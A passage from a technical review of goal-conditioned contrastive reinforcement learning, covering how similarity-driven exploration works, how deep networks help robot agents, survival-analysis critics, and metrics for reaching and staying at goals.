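To see whether neural networks were responsible, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version without any. It keeps a list of 16 numbers for each state and updates the lists directly with the InfoNCE rule. They ran it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three positions without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They measured the correlation between how often the agent visited a state and how similar that state was to the goal. The correlation started high and turned negative while the agent was still searching, because the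 states it kept visiting became less similar to the goal. It became positive once the agent had found the goal. The pattern was the same with three, four and five discs.

They then removed the lists and stored one number for each pair of states, giving their similarity. With the same training rule, this agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. This is probably because a table entry for a state and the goal can change only when the goal is in the data, which never happens before the first success. When each state has a list, any change to the list alters that state's similarity to every other state, including a goal the agent has not yet reached.

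In a third experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the goal with a random list of numbers that matched no state in the four-room maze. The representations of the rooms all began close to this imaginary goal and moved away until they were at right angles to it. The first room the agent visited moved away first, and the last room it reached moved last. When they commanded a different random goal in each episode, the visited rooms' similarity to the goal did not fall to zero, and the agent often got stuck in small areas. Commanding a single goal therefore helps exploration by sending the agent to places whose similarity to that goal still needs correcting.

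These experiments show the critic responding to visits. Others changed the similarity, or the agent's position, to see whether the behaviour followed:

- Partway through training, Bastankhah and colleagues moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal. It went to the nearest region of high similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal.
- They gave a patch of floor in the top-right room the same representation as the goal and held it fixed. The agent visited that room far more often. Even in episodes when it reached the true goal, it frequently made a detour through the patch.
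- They gave every state in one room the exact opposite of the goal's representation, for a similarity of −1. The agent avoided the room both during training and afterwards, and found other routes to the goal.

The patch result is the most striking, but it is partly a product of the set-up. In normal training, the critic would have lowered the patch's similarity to the goal after a few failed visits, but holding the patch fixed prevented this. The test with the moved starting point is better evidence about ordinary agents because it left the critic unaltered. It suggests that an agent partway through training heads for what resembles the goal, which is not always the goal it was given.

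Bastankhah and colleagues present the avoided room as a step towards safer exploration, though they describe the experiments as preliminary. The approach worked in a maze where they knew in advance which states to mark. A robot's designer would first have to work out which states are dangerous.

### From mazes to robot arms

Exploring a maze means going to places, but the bin-picking arm also had to learn to close its gripper around a block, and none of the maze experiments shows how a falling similarity score produces that. Bastankhah and colleagues observed that the arm's hand moved towards regions of high similarity, and that the similarity of those regions then fell, as the explanation predicts. But they didn't alter the arm's representations to see whether its behaviour changed, so the causal evidence comes from mazes alone. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism is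 at work in StarCraft, but did not test it.

The results on impossible goals don't agree either. In the four-room maze, the agent with the imaginary goal went everywhere, and once all the similarities had reached zero, it wandered at random. Liu and colleagues had earlier given an unreachable goal in a maze to an agent that used neural networks. It headed towards the goal, got stuck and didn't explore much. Perhaps the network, which received positions as coordinates, kept treating the states nearest the impossible goal as similar to it. Bastankhah and colleagues' imaginary goal had no coordinates, so no state was near it.

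In a plain four-room maze with 121 cells, the single-goal CRL agent searched almost everywhere, visiting 90% of the cells, compared with 82% for a method that seeks novelty for its own sake. Its exploration looked more directed when Bastankhah and colleagues added a third dimension in which the agent could move freely but had no need to. Single-goal CRL then visited about 40% of the enlarged maze, while the novelty-seeking method visited about 65%. The researchers have not proved any bound on how much experience single-goal CRL needs.

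All three papers also come from overlapping teams, with Eysenbach as a co-author of each, so replications by other groups would be worth having.

### Is it still "reward-free"?

Liu and colleagues put "without rewards" in their subtitle, while Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the agent maximises a reward. Both are right, because they use "reward" in different senses.

The method has an equivalent reward, which Eysenbach and colleagues used in their 2022 analysis. Liu and colleagues note that, with a finite set of states, their objective is the same as maximising a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A sceptic could fairly say that this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward left out of the description.

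A reward of 1 at the goal explains almost nothing about the agent's early behaviour, which weakens this objection. In bin-picking, that reward would have been zero throughout roughly the first nine thousand episodes, whether the arm lifted the block or did nothing. SAC received almost the same kind of reward and rarely made progress.

The similarity reward explains more of the agent's behaviour than the official objective does. It differs from state to state before the agent has had any success, and it predicts detours and avoidance that the official objective does not. These predictions matter because, for almost any policy, someone could construct a reward afterwards that the policy maximises. Here the researchers specified the reward first, and when they changed it by hand, the agent went somewhere else.

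This reward is unusual because the critic changes it with every batch, so the agent does not maximise a single total over the whole of training. An agent that visits a room because it scores highly will later avoid that room, because the visit lowers its score.

"Reward-free" is a fair description of what people supply. They give the agent a goal state and don't have to score the steps towards it, which avoids most of the mistakes that designers make with hand-written rewards. But a similarity reward still drives the agent's behaviour. Anyone who wants to predict where the agent will go next should look at that reward, and the name could discourage them from doing so.

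### Does it take a large network?

Network size, a common explanation for surprising abilities in AI systems, can't explain them here. The arm that learned to pick up blocks used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, which is small by any current standard, and the Tower of Hanoi agent had no network.

The exploration does seem to need compression. A puzzle with three discs has 27 arrangements, so a table of similarities between them has 729 entries, while a list of 16 numbers for each arrangement takes only 432. The lists can't set every similarity independently, which allows the critic to rule out states without ever having seen the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues call these lists low-rank representations and attribute the exploration to them.

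However, Bastankhah and colleagues gave the version without networks the true rules for how each action changes the state, so it only had to learn which states were worth visiting. An agent controlling a robot arm also has to learn what its actions do, and the arm's positions vary continuously, so no table could list them all. With a network, when the critic lowers the similarity of one failed path, the similarity of nearby unvisited states tends to drop too, so the agent doesn't have to rule them out one by one. The tabular result therefore shows that this kind of exploration can arise without a network in small puzzles and mazes, but not that network size is irrelevant to how hard a goal the agent can reach.

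## What deeper networks and more data change

The arm that learned to pick up a block used networks with two hidden layers, and contrastive agents in JaxGCRL normally use four. Wang and colleagues kept the contrastive objective and trained agents with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on ten JaxGCRL tasks, and with up to 1,024 layers on one of them. The deeper agents scored far higher, and some moved in ways that the shallow ones did not. The study won one of the four best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

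Three of the tasks use a robot arm, four are ant mazes, and three use a humanoid robot, either on open ground or in a maze. Each agent trained for 100 to 400 million steps, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues ran the main comparison with five random seeds per setting, but could run only three for most other experiments.

### Making a deep network trainable

Stacking extra layers usually makes a network harder to train. The program works out how to change each weight by passing a correction backwards from the loss through every layer, and over dozens of layers this correction can fade away or blow up. Wang and colleagues combined three existing remedies:

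- A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, $h_{i+1}=h_i+F_i(h_i)$. The block then only has to learn a change to what it receives, and corrections have a short route back to the early layers.
- Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard range.
- Swish is a smooth version of the non-linear step that follows each layer. It replaces ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero.

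Each block contains four layers, so a 64-layer network has 16 blocks. The actor and the critic's two networks are deepened together, and the quoted depth applies to each. Performance dropped sharply without layer normalisation, and networks with ReLU gained much less from depth. Even with all three remedies, the actor's loss exploded at the start of training with 1,024 layers, so Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic.

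### Scores on the ten tasks

All ten tasks improved between 4 and 64 layers. These six show the range, with scores given as time at goal out of 1,000 steps:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio | Steps gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (open ground) | 12.6 | 649 | 52 | 636 |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 | 454 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 | 275 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 | 172 |
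| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 | 156 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 | 59 |

The ratios are a poor guide to how much the agents improved. Humanoid Big Maze has by far the largest ratio but the smallest gain in steps of all ten tasks. Its shallow agent averaged 0.06 steps per episode at the goal, with a margin of error of 0.04, so a tiny change in that baseline could halve or double the ratio. The deep agent still spent 94% of the episode away from the goal. The Humanoid result on open ground is much more impressive, because the robot went from almost never being at the goal to spending most of the episode there.

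Earlier work on larger networks for reinforcement learning mostly made them wider, with more units per layer. Extra width helped here too, but less than extra depth. In the three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two, an 8-layer network with 256 units per layer outperformed every wider 4-layer network, including one with 2,048 units per layer.

The deeper networks also had far fewer weights than the wider ones. A layer that connects 256 units to another 256 has 256², or 65,536, weights, so 32 of these layers have about 2 million. A layer that connects 2,048 units to another 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights, so four of them have about 17 million. In general, the number of weights grows with the square of the width and in proportion to the depth. Wang and colleagues reverse this relationship, although their own example, in which the wide network has far more parameters, fits the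 correct version. They are right that adding depth takes less memory than adding width. Depth has less of an advantage in computing time, because the computer has to work through the layers one after another.

### From falling to vaulting

The videos of the humanoid are more informative than its scores. It falls over or throws itself at the target when the network has 4 layers, but walks there upright when the network has 16.

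In the U-maze, a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal. The 64-layer agent struggles to get around it and collapses. At 256 layers, some agents fold forwards and launch themselves over the wall, while others sit on top of it and wriggle across. d'Oleire Uquillas describes the launch as a faster alternative to walking around. The training objective doesn't favour walking around, because the command specifies only where to end up.

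Performance jumps at a certain network depth, which Wang and colleagues call the critical depth. It was 8 layers for Ant Big Maze and 64 for Humanoid U-Maze, where scores kept rising at 256 and 1,024 layers. The researchers expect even deeper networks to do better on the hardest tasks, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

### Why depth helps

Deeper networks help partly because their critics score routes more accurately. In the U4-maze, the ant has to start by moving away from its goal. Wang and colleagues coloured each position in the maze by the critic's score. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions a short straight-line distance from the goal, even on the wrong side of a wall. A hand-written reward for speed towards the goal would have the same flaw. The 64-layer critic's scores were highest around the goal and tapered off along the inside of the corridor, so an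 ant could follow them round the bend.

In one successful humanoid run, the 64-layer critic also spread out its representations of the last few states near the goal, while the 4-layer critic bunched them together. Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks use more of their capacity for the states that matter most for the task. This is a reasonable reading, but it is based on a picture of that one run.

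An agent with a better critic should also collect better data. A deep agent might therefore do well because its network can represent a better policy, or because it explores more and so has more to learn from. Wang and colleagues separated these explanations by training three agents at the same time. A collector acted in the environment and filled the replay buffer. The other two agents, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that buffer and never added to it.

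When a deep network collected the data, a deep learner did much better than a shallow one in all three environments tested. Both learned from the same data, so exploration can't explain the gap. When a shallow network collected the data, both learners did badly, so extra capacity couldn't make up for poor data. Depth therefore seems to improve both exploration and learning from the collected data, and each benefit depends on the other.

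This is the study's best evidence about causes, though it may overstate the role of capacity. A contrastive critic learns where the collector's behaviour leads, and neither learner could gather fresh data to correct its own mistakes. A shallow learner probably behaves less like a deep collector than a deep learner does, so the lack of fresh data may have hurt its performance more.

Deeper agents were also better at stitching, or combining short trips into long ones. In a modified U-maze, Wang and colleagues trained ants only on starts and goals up to 3 units apart, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away, on the other side of the wall. Agents with 4 layers reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units from the start. Those with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal. This fits the earlier experiments with boxes on a grid, where network size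 mattered more for stitching than the choice between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning.

Finally, larger batches made little difference to 4-layer humanoid agents but improved the deeper ones. A larger batch gives the critic more wrong answers to rule out for each state and action, and perhaps only a deep network can learn much from this harder task.

### Where depth does not help

The gains depend heavily on the training method. Wang and colleagues also tried deeper networks with SAC and TD3, a similar algorithm, and found that neither improved beyond 4 layers, even with hindsight relabelling. Goal-conditioned imitation improved with depth on Arm Push Easy but made no progress on the humanoid or in Ant Big Maze.

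Wang and colleagues suspect that the type of loss is responsible. The contrastive critic learns by classification, picking the true future from a list, whereas SAC and TD3 learn by regression, predicting a number that changes during training. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its method uses a critic that classifies when the agent will reach the goal. The method also improved with depth, and with 32 layers it beat 64-layer contrastive agents on 7 of 12 tasks.

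Deep contrastive agents outperformed all the baselines on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where SAC learned from fewer steps and the contrastive agents eventually scored about the same. SAC also finished much sooner, taking 3 hours in Humanoid U-Maze compared with 47 for the 64-layer contrastive agent. In the humanoid task on open ground, the deep contrastive agent overtook SAC, but it needed 6.4 hours to pass a score that SAC had reached in half an hour. In the other seven tasks, the deep contrastive agents passed SAC's final score in less time than SAC took to train.

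Training time grows steeply at the largest network sizes. In the Humanoid U-Maze runs that went up to 1,024 layers, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers, 17 hours with 64 and 134 hours with 1,024.

Deeper networks mostly didn't help when the agents learned from a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues tested this offline setting on three tasks from OGBench, a collection of recorded robot behaviour. Going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse on two of them and slightly better on the third, an ant maze designed to test stitching. Deepening only the critic didn't solve the problem, and neither did starting the critic's final layers with very small weights.

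This is puzzling, since the deep learner in the collector experiment never acted in the environment either. One difference is that its buffer kept filling with new trajectories from an improving agent, while an offline dataset never changes. A deep network may need new data to avoid overfitting. Wang and colleagues leave the question open. For now, their results support deeper networks for agents that can practise in the environment, but provide little reason to use them on recorded data.

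### Layers that do very little

A 64-layer network may not need all 64 layers. In language models, researchers have found that many late layers barely change what passes through them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, argue that the standard arrangement of residual connections is partly to blame. Normally, each block's shortcut starts at the block immediately before it. ANCRe instead gives block *j* a weighted mixture of all the earlier outputs,

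$$\sum_{i<j}p_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad \sum_{i<j}p_{ij}=1,$$

where $x_i$ is the output of block *i* (or the original input, for *i* = 0) and training adjusts the weights $p_{ij}$ along with the rest of the network.

Zhang and colleagues tested ANCRe on four of the contrastive tasks, using the settings of Wang and colleagues and 100 million steps. A 16-layer network with the new connections matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer network. Much of the benefit of going from 16 to 64 layers may therefore come from making the network easier to train, rather than from a need for 64 successive stages of computation. Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in their deepest critics, where later blocks tended to make smaller changes to their input.

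Changing the critic's input can also reduce the need for depth. A single torque command affects the ant for a fraction of a second and contains little information about where it is heading. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) gave the critic a sequence of three actions and had the actor output three at once. With JaxGCRL's default networks, this roughly doubled time at goal on average across 11 tasks. On the humanoid and Ant Hardest Maze, 2-layer networks with these action sequences did about as well as 16-layer networks without them. Bortkiewicz and Eysenbach worked on both this paper and the 1000-layer study. The closest thing to an outside check on the 1000-layer study comes from the ANCRe team, which is separate.

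These results suggest that critical depth depends on more than the task. The humanoid walked at 16 layers with one arrangement of connections, one action at a time and one loss. Changing any of these could change the critical depth, so it doesn't measure how much computation walking requires.

### More experience

The collector experiment shows that data quality matters, but it doesn't show how much more data would help a deep agent. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues made Ant Big Maze four times larger in each direction and increased training to a billion steps. The contrastive agents reached the goal in fewer than 30% of episodes, while agents trained with the survival method stayed above 80%. The goal region stayed the same size, so the ant had to travel further to reach a target that was smaller relative to the maze. A billion training steps didn't make up for the contrastive objective's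 poor performance over long distances.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) examined more systematically how to trade network size against data for agents with ordinary rewards. They trained agents at a range of computing budgets on two games: Starpilot, in which the agent flies a spaceship and shoots enemies, and Craftax, in which it gathers resources, fights and explores dungeons. The total computation $C$ is the computation per frame, $M$, multiplied by the number of frames, $D$. For each budget they found the best network size, expressed as computation per frame $M^*$, then fitted a power law, $M^*\propto C^{0.44}$ for Starpilot and $M^*\propto C^{0.43}$ for Craftax.

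Since $D=C/M$, the best amount of data grows as roughly $C^{0.56}$. With ten times the computing power, a designer should therefore use a network about 2.7 times as expensive to run and train it on about 3.6 times as much data. Zheng and colleagues used their fitted laws to plan a Craftax run of 135 billion frames, which scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. (That earlier agent had used only 4 billion frames.)

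These exponents may not apply to the ant or the humanoid, because Zheng and colleagues used a single reward-based algorithm and widened their networks at a fixed depth. They fitted their scaling law to small runs and then checked its predictions against runs with 10 and 100 times the computation, which is the kind of check a scaling law needs before anyone relies on it.

### Are the jumps real?

Researchers often say that an ability emerges when small models lack it and it appears suddenly at a larger size. Wang and colleagues describe the jumps they found at critical depths this way. That description is accurate only if the agents improved suddenly, rather than improving steadily on measurements that made the progress look sudden.

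Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from the choice of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose an underlying score rises smoothly with scale *s*, as $z_s=a\log s+b$, but the benchmark records only whether $z_s$ exceeds a threshold. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 when $z_s$ crosses the threshold.

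Time at goal has a threshold of this kind. Suppose that each doubling of depth cuts the steps an ant needs to get through a maze by 30%, from 1,600 at depth 4 to 1,120, 784, 549 and 384 at depths 8, 16, 32 and 64. If episodes end after 1,000 steps and the ant stays at the goal once it arrives, its time at goal is 0, 0, 216, 451 and 616 steps. The ant improves at a constant rate, but a graph of its time at goal would seem to show a new ability appearing at 16 layers.

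The spacing of the depths makes jumps even harder to identify. Wang and colleagues built their networks from four-layer blocks, so the two smallest possible networks had 4 and 8 layers. A critical depth of 8 in Ant Big Maze therefore means that the 8-layer network did much better than the 4-layer one. This is a large effect of depth, but it is weak evidence about whether the change was abrupt.

The changes in gait are better evidence of a real change in behaviour, because walking differs from falling no matter how close to the goal a humanoid must get to count as successful. But they don't show that learning was sudden. A humanoid that corrects its lean slightly too weakly will topple, while one that corrects it slightly more strongly will stay up, so a gradual improvement in control could still produce an abrupt change from falling to walking.

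In Craftax, agents' ratings rose smoothly even though their behaviour changed abruptly. Zheng and colleagues found that the average reward per episode was hard to extrapolate, so they also compared agents using Elo, the rating system from chess. Two agents played the same set of game levels, and the one with the higher reward on a level won it. Elo rose steadily, by 224 points in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computation, enough for the stronger agent to win about 78% of the time. Yet over a narrow range of low computation levels, the agents largely stopped fighting enemies and learned to enter the dungeon instead. During this switch, a smaller network beat a larger one. Elo depends on who wins and not by how much, so it can hide real jumps in ability as well as artificial ones.

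Some jumps in language models' performance also persist under a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced the accuracy score on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only once the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level.

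Random variation between training runs can produce jumps too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models on addition, changing only the random seed among models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do it and those that couldn't, even when measured with a continuous loss. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump.

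Something similar could have happened in the robot experiments, which used three to five seeds. Suppose the chance of learning to walk were 30% at one depth and 70% at the next. With three runs at each depth, there is about a one in nine chance that all three fail at the first and all three succeed at the second, which would look like a clean threshold.

Luck with seeds can't explain the whole humanoid result. At 64 layers, the score was 649 with a margin of 19. If that margin is the standard error over five runs, individual runs differed by only about 40 steps, so all five almost certainly learned to reach the goal and stay there. At 4 layers, the score was 12.6 with a margin of 1.3, so all five almost certainly failed. Luck could affect where the jump seems to occur, but not whether the deep agents are better. The Humanoid Big Maze result is less clear. Its score of 59 steps had a margin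 of 21, which would fit a mixture of runs that found the goal and runs that rarely did.

An experiment could settle the matter for walking by training perhaps 50 humanoids at each of 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers, and recording how long each one stayed upright, how close it got to the goal and how long it spent there. At the speeds that Wang and colleagues report, this would take roughly 500 hours of computing, less than four of their runs at 1,024 layers.

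## Reaching a goal and staying there

"Reaching a goal" can mean touching the target once, as soon as possible, or arriving and staying there. For example, a humanoid can reach its target by throwing itself at it, even if it falls over, or by walking to it and standing there. An agent trained to touch the target as soon as possible can be very bad at staying there.

### Two scores for one episode

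Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues define a score for each meaning. Let $B(g)$ be the goal region, which contains every state within a fixed distance of the goal *g*, and let *H* be the number of steps in an episode. The success rate (SR) and the time at goal, or goal occupancy (GO), are

$$\text{SR}=\Pr\big(s_t\in B(g)\text{ for some }t\le H\big),\qquad \text{GO}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in B(g)\}\right],$$

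where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one ant enters the goal region in every episode but skids out after 5 steps. Another reaches it in only half of its episodes, but in those it arrives at step 300 and stays for the remaining 700 steps. The first ant has a success rate of 100% and an average time at goal of 5 steps, while the second has a success rate of 50% and an average time at goal of 350 steps.

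Success rate and time at goal often rise together. When Korniak and colleagues gave contrastive agents sequences of three actions, the average success rate rose by 93% and time at goal by 111%. But the two scores can also diverge completely, depending on the training objective.

A contrastive critic estimates occupancy, so in principle it favours staying at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that arrives after 100 steps and stays for good gives the goal region an occupancy of about 0.37. If it leaves 5 steps after arriving, the occupancy is about 0.018.

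### Predicting the step of arrival

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, applied it to the time an agent takes to reach a goal. Their critic predicts a hazard for each future step, which is the probability of arriving at that step if the agent has not arrived before. The probability that the agent has still not arrived after step *t* is the survival probability,

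$$S(t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big),$$

where $h(k)$ is the hazard at step *k*. "Surviving" here means failing to reach the goal, so a good agent keeps it low. For example, with hazards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25:

| Step | Hazard | Chance of arriving at this step | Chance of still not having arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 |

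In a task that penalises the agent by 1 for every step until it arrives and then ends, the value of a state is minus the expected total discounted penalty, $V=-\sum_t\gamma^t S(t)$. In the example, the first three steps add 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.5 to the expected penalty, ignoring the discount. This penalty is an implicit reward. The critic learns only from recorded arrival times, and the formula turns its predictions into a value.

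Many episodes end before the agent reaches the goal. Statisticians call such a record censored, because it shows only that the arrival time is longer than the episode. The critic can still be trained on censored records, using the probability it assigns to the agent not having arrived yet. The example critic assigns a probability of 0.1 to arrival at step 2, so an episode with that outcome has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30. It assigns 0.3 to no arrival by the end of step 2, so an episode that stops there without arrival has a loss of −log 0.3 = 1.20. As in contrastive learning, relabelling turns each trajectory into examples for many goals.

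The theory assumes that the reason an episode stops is unrelated to when the agent would have reached the goal. A time limit satisfies this assumption, but a fall does not, because a fallen robot is unlikely to reach the goal at all. *SVL* leaves falls to future work.

Its experiments used fixed datasets and measured success rates. With the same type of actor, the survival critic reached 45% in the largest humanoid maze, compared with 7% for a contrastive critic. The contrastive critic did better in the largest ant maze, at 50% to 43%. Adding a second policy that chose intermediate goals raised the survival critic's humanoid result to 81%, compared with 12% for a temporal-difference critic with the same two policies.

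### Full speed, then a fall

A well-known side effect of minimising arrival time is that an agent can reach its goal moving too fast to stop there. For example, a puck on ice has to cover 8 metres and can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared. If it accelerates all the way, it arrives after 4 seconds, moving at 4 metres per second. To stop at the target, it must start braking halfway, and the trip takes 5.7 seconds. An objective that counts only the time before arrival favours the first plan. Engineers call this bang-bang control, because the best action is always at one extreme or the other.

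Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues saw the same thing when they extended survival learning to agents that practise in a simulator. The humanoid's success rate rose from below 40% with 4 layers to 100% with 32, yet its time at goal stayed negligible at every depth because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target learned to hit the cube hard enough to send it through the target. Its success rate rose from about 40% to 90%, again with almost no time at goal, so depth would have appeared to solve both tasks if only success rates had been measured.

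The ant performed well with the same objective. In the U4-maze it overshot the goal slightly, but it was still on its feet, so it could turn round and come back. It had a success rate of 100% and spent more than 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

### Requiring the agent to stay

An agent can be trained to stay at a goal by counting an arrival only if it then spends *k* consecutive steps there. During training, the program takes *k* consecutive states from a trajectory as the relabelled goal, and the critic predicts when the agent will match the whole sequence. To train the actor, the program fills the sequence with *k* copies of a single goal. If *k* is 32, a humanoid that dives through the target in 5 steps does not count as having arrived.

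With *k* = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached the goal, and both scores rose with network depth. At 32 layers, it spent nearly 600 steps at the goal. The arm needed *k* = 20.

Thirty-two steps is a small part of an episode, but the humanoid stayed at the goal for hundreds, probably because the actor has no record of how long it has been there. At every step, the critic scores the actor's action by how soon a new run of 32 steps can begin, so an agent already at the goal does best to stay there.

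Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also prove a lower bound on time at goal,

$$\text{GO}\ge(1-p_k)\big(H-\mathbb{E}[\min(T_k,H)]\big),$$

where $T_k$ is the arrival time under the new definition and $p_k$ is the highest probability, at any step after arrival, that the agent is outside the goal region. If the agent arrives after 200 steps on average and $p_k$ is 0.1, it must spend at least 720 of 1,000 steps there. With *k* = 1, they measured a $p_k$ of about 1 for both robots. For the arm it fell to 0.30 with *k* = 4, because a cube at rest stays where it is. The humanoid has to keep balancing, and its $p_k$ was still near 1 with *k* = 8 and about 0.43 with *k* = 32. The designer therefore has to choose *k* to suit the robot.

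The 32-layer agents beat 64-layer contrastive agents in 7 of 12 environments and performed far better in the enlarged ant maze. Most of their advantage was in ant mazes, where they typically reached the goal within about 200 steps and stayed there. On the open-ground humanoid task, they scored nearly 600, no better than the 649 that Wang and colleagues reported for contrastive learning.

The survival agents did worse than contrastive ones on Arm Push Hard. Random exploration rarely made the arm touch the cube, so relabelling produced few useful examples to learn from. In a later rerun by a separate team, the survival agents also did poorly on Arm Push Easy, scoring below 100 compared with about 800 in the original experiments, even though the rerun used the published value of *k*. The cause of this discrepancy is unclear.

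### Why contrastive agents struggle over long distances

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues blame the uniformity-tolerance dilemma, a problem that Wang and Liu (2020) identified in image recognition in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. A contrastive loss pushes apart the representations of any two images that aren't altered copies of the same one. This spreads the representations evenly (uniformity), which helps to tell images apart. But it also pushes apart the representations of two different photographs of dogs, which destroys the useful information that they are alike. Wang and Liu call a loss tolerant if it leaves such pairs close together.

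The balance depends on the temperature τ, a number that divides every score before the exponential. Suppose two mismatched images have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the original. The loss pushes the closer one away about 7 times as hard as the other at τ = 0.2, and about 300 times as hard at τ = 0.07. The closer image is more likely to show the same kind of object as the original. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) argues that no fixed temperature serves both aims well, and adjusts the temperature during training.

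In a maze, two neighbouring positions that the ant visited in different episodes would be like two dog photographs. If the loss pushes them apart, the critic may lose information about how places connect, which would matter most on long routes. The survival loss doesn't force representations to spread out.

This explanation is plausible, but Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues assert it without testing it, and it may not carry over well from images to mazes. In the image task, a photograph matches only copies of itself, but neighbouring positions in a maze tend to come after the same earlier actions, so the contrastive loss also tends to keep them together.

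The discount factor could explain part of the gap instead. The survival agents used γ = 0.999 on most tasks, while contrastive agents normally use 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the program samples a goal more than 500 steps after the current state less than 1% of the time. With γ = 0.999, it does so about 61% of the time, before accounting for episodes that end sooner. Training both methods with the same discount factor would help separate the two explanations.

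### Futures lost to a fall

Contrastive agents also fall over at the goal, which is surprising if their critic estimates occupancy. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, trace this to how the program picks future states from episodes that end in failure. It can pick only states from before the fall, and treats them as the agent's whole future.

Suppose one action leads to the goal and 500 steps of safe standing, and another leads to the goal and a fall after 10 steps. Both supply positive examples at the goal, so the critic scores them about equally. But the 10 steps before the fall make up only $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, of the discounted future, while the 500 steps make up more than 99%. Li and colleagues call this share the survival mass, *Z*, where surviving means not falling. They train a small network to predict *Z* and add the logarithm of the prediction to the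 score the actor maximises. This subtracts about 2.3 from the score of the action that leads to a fall and barely changes the other score.

They also give less weight to short trajectories when training the critic, but most of the improvement comes from the change to the actor. On a humanoid task with 16-layer networks, the actor change alone raised time at goal from 14 to 289 steps. The critic change alone raised it to 28, and both together raised it to 297. In tests on 12 tasks with 64-layer networks (8 layers for two simpler robots), the full method increased average time at goal and average time before failure on every task. The share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal rose on seven tasks and fell on five, so some of the gain came from staying at the goal longer rather than reaching it more often.

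Li and colleagues made these tasks slippery and weakened some of the humanoid's joints, so their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. In their experiments on network depth, 8-layer agents with the correction matched or beat 64-layer agents without it. For robots that fall easily, some of the apparent need for deep networks may come from a flaw in the objective.

### Predicting both arrival and staying

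*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) combines the two objectives. It keeps the hazard predictions and adds an output that estimates the probability of being at the goal at each future step. This probability drops to zero after a fall. The actor maximises a weighted sum of the two resulting values, and staying gets more weight when more of the recent episodes end in falls.

ChronoSRL also trains the distance between the critic's representations to match travel time. If the agent took τ steps to reach a goal, the target distance is $-\tau\log\gamma$, and a separate loss pushes unreached goals further away. Distance alone would be a poor basis for choosing actions because it doesn't reflect how often they succeed. Bohlinger and Peters give the example of two actions that reach the goal in 200 steps when they succeed, with one succeeding 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both have the same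 target distance, but their survival values are −226 and −587 respectively. Agents that only minimised the distance hardly learned anything.

With 8 layers, ChronoSRL reached the goal in at least 98% of episodes in all four ant mazes, compared with 34% to 92% for contrastive and survival agents. It typically needed about 30 million steps to match their best score after 100 million. Without the prediction of staying, the humanoid still reached the goal in 98% of episodes, but it lost 426 steps per episode to falls instead of 106.

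The travel-time distances, which give the method its name, seem to matter less than giving the agent two actions at a time. In the hardest ant maze, the full method's average score over training was 682 steps. The score was 674 when Bohlinger and Peters shuffled the travel times among the examples, and 486 when they did not give the agent two actions at a time.

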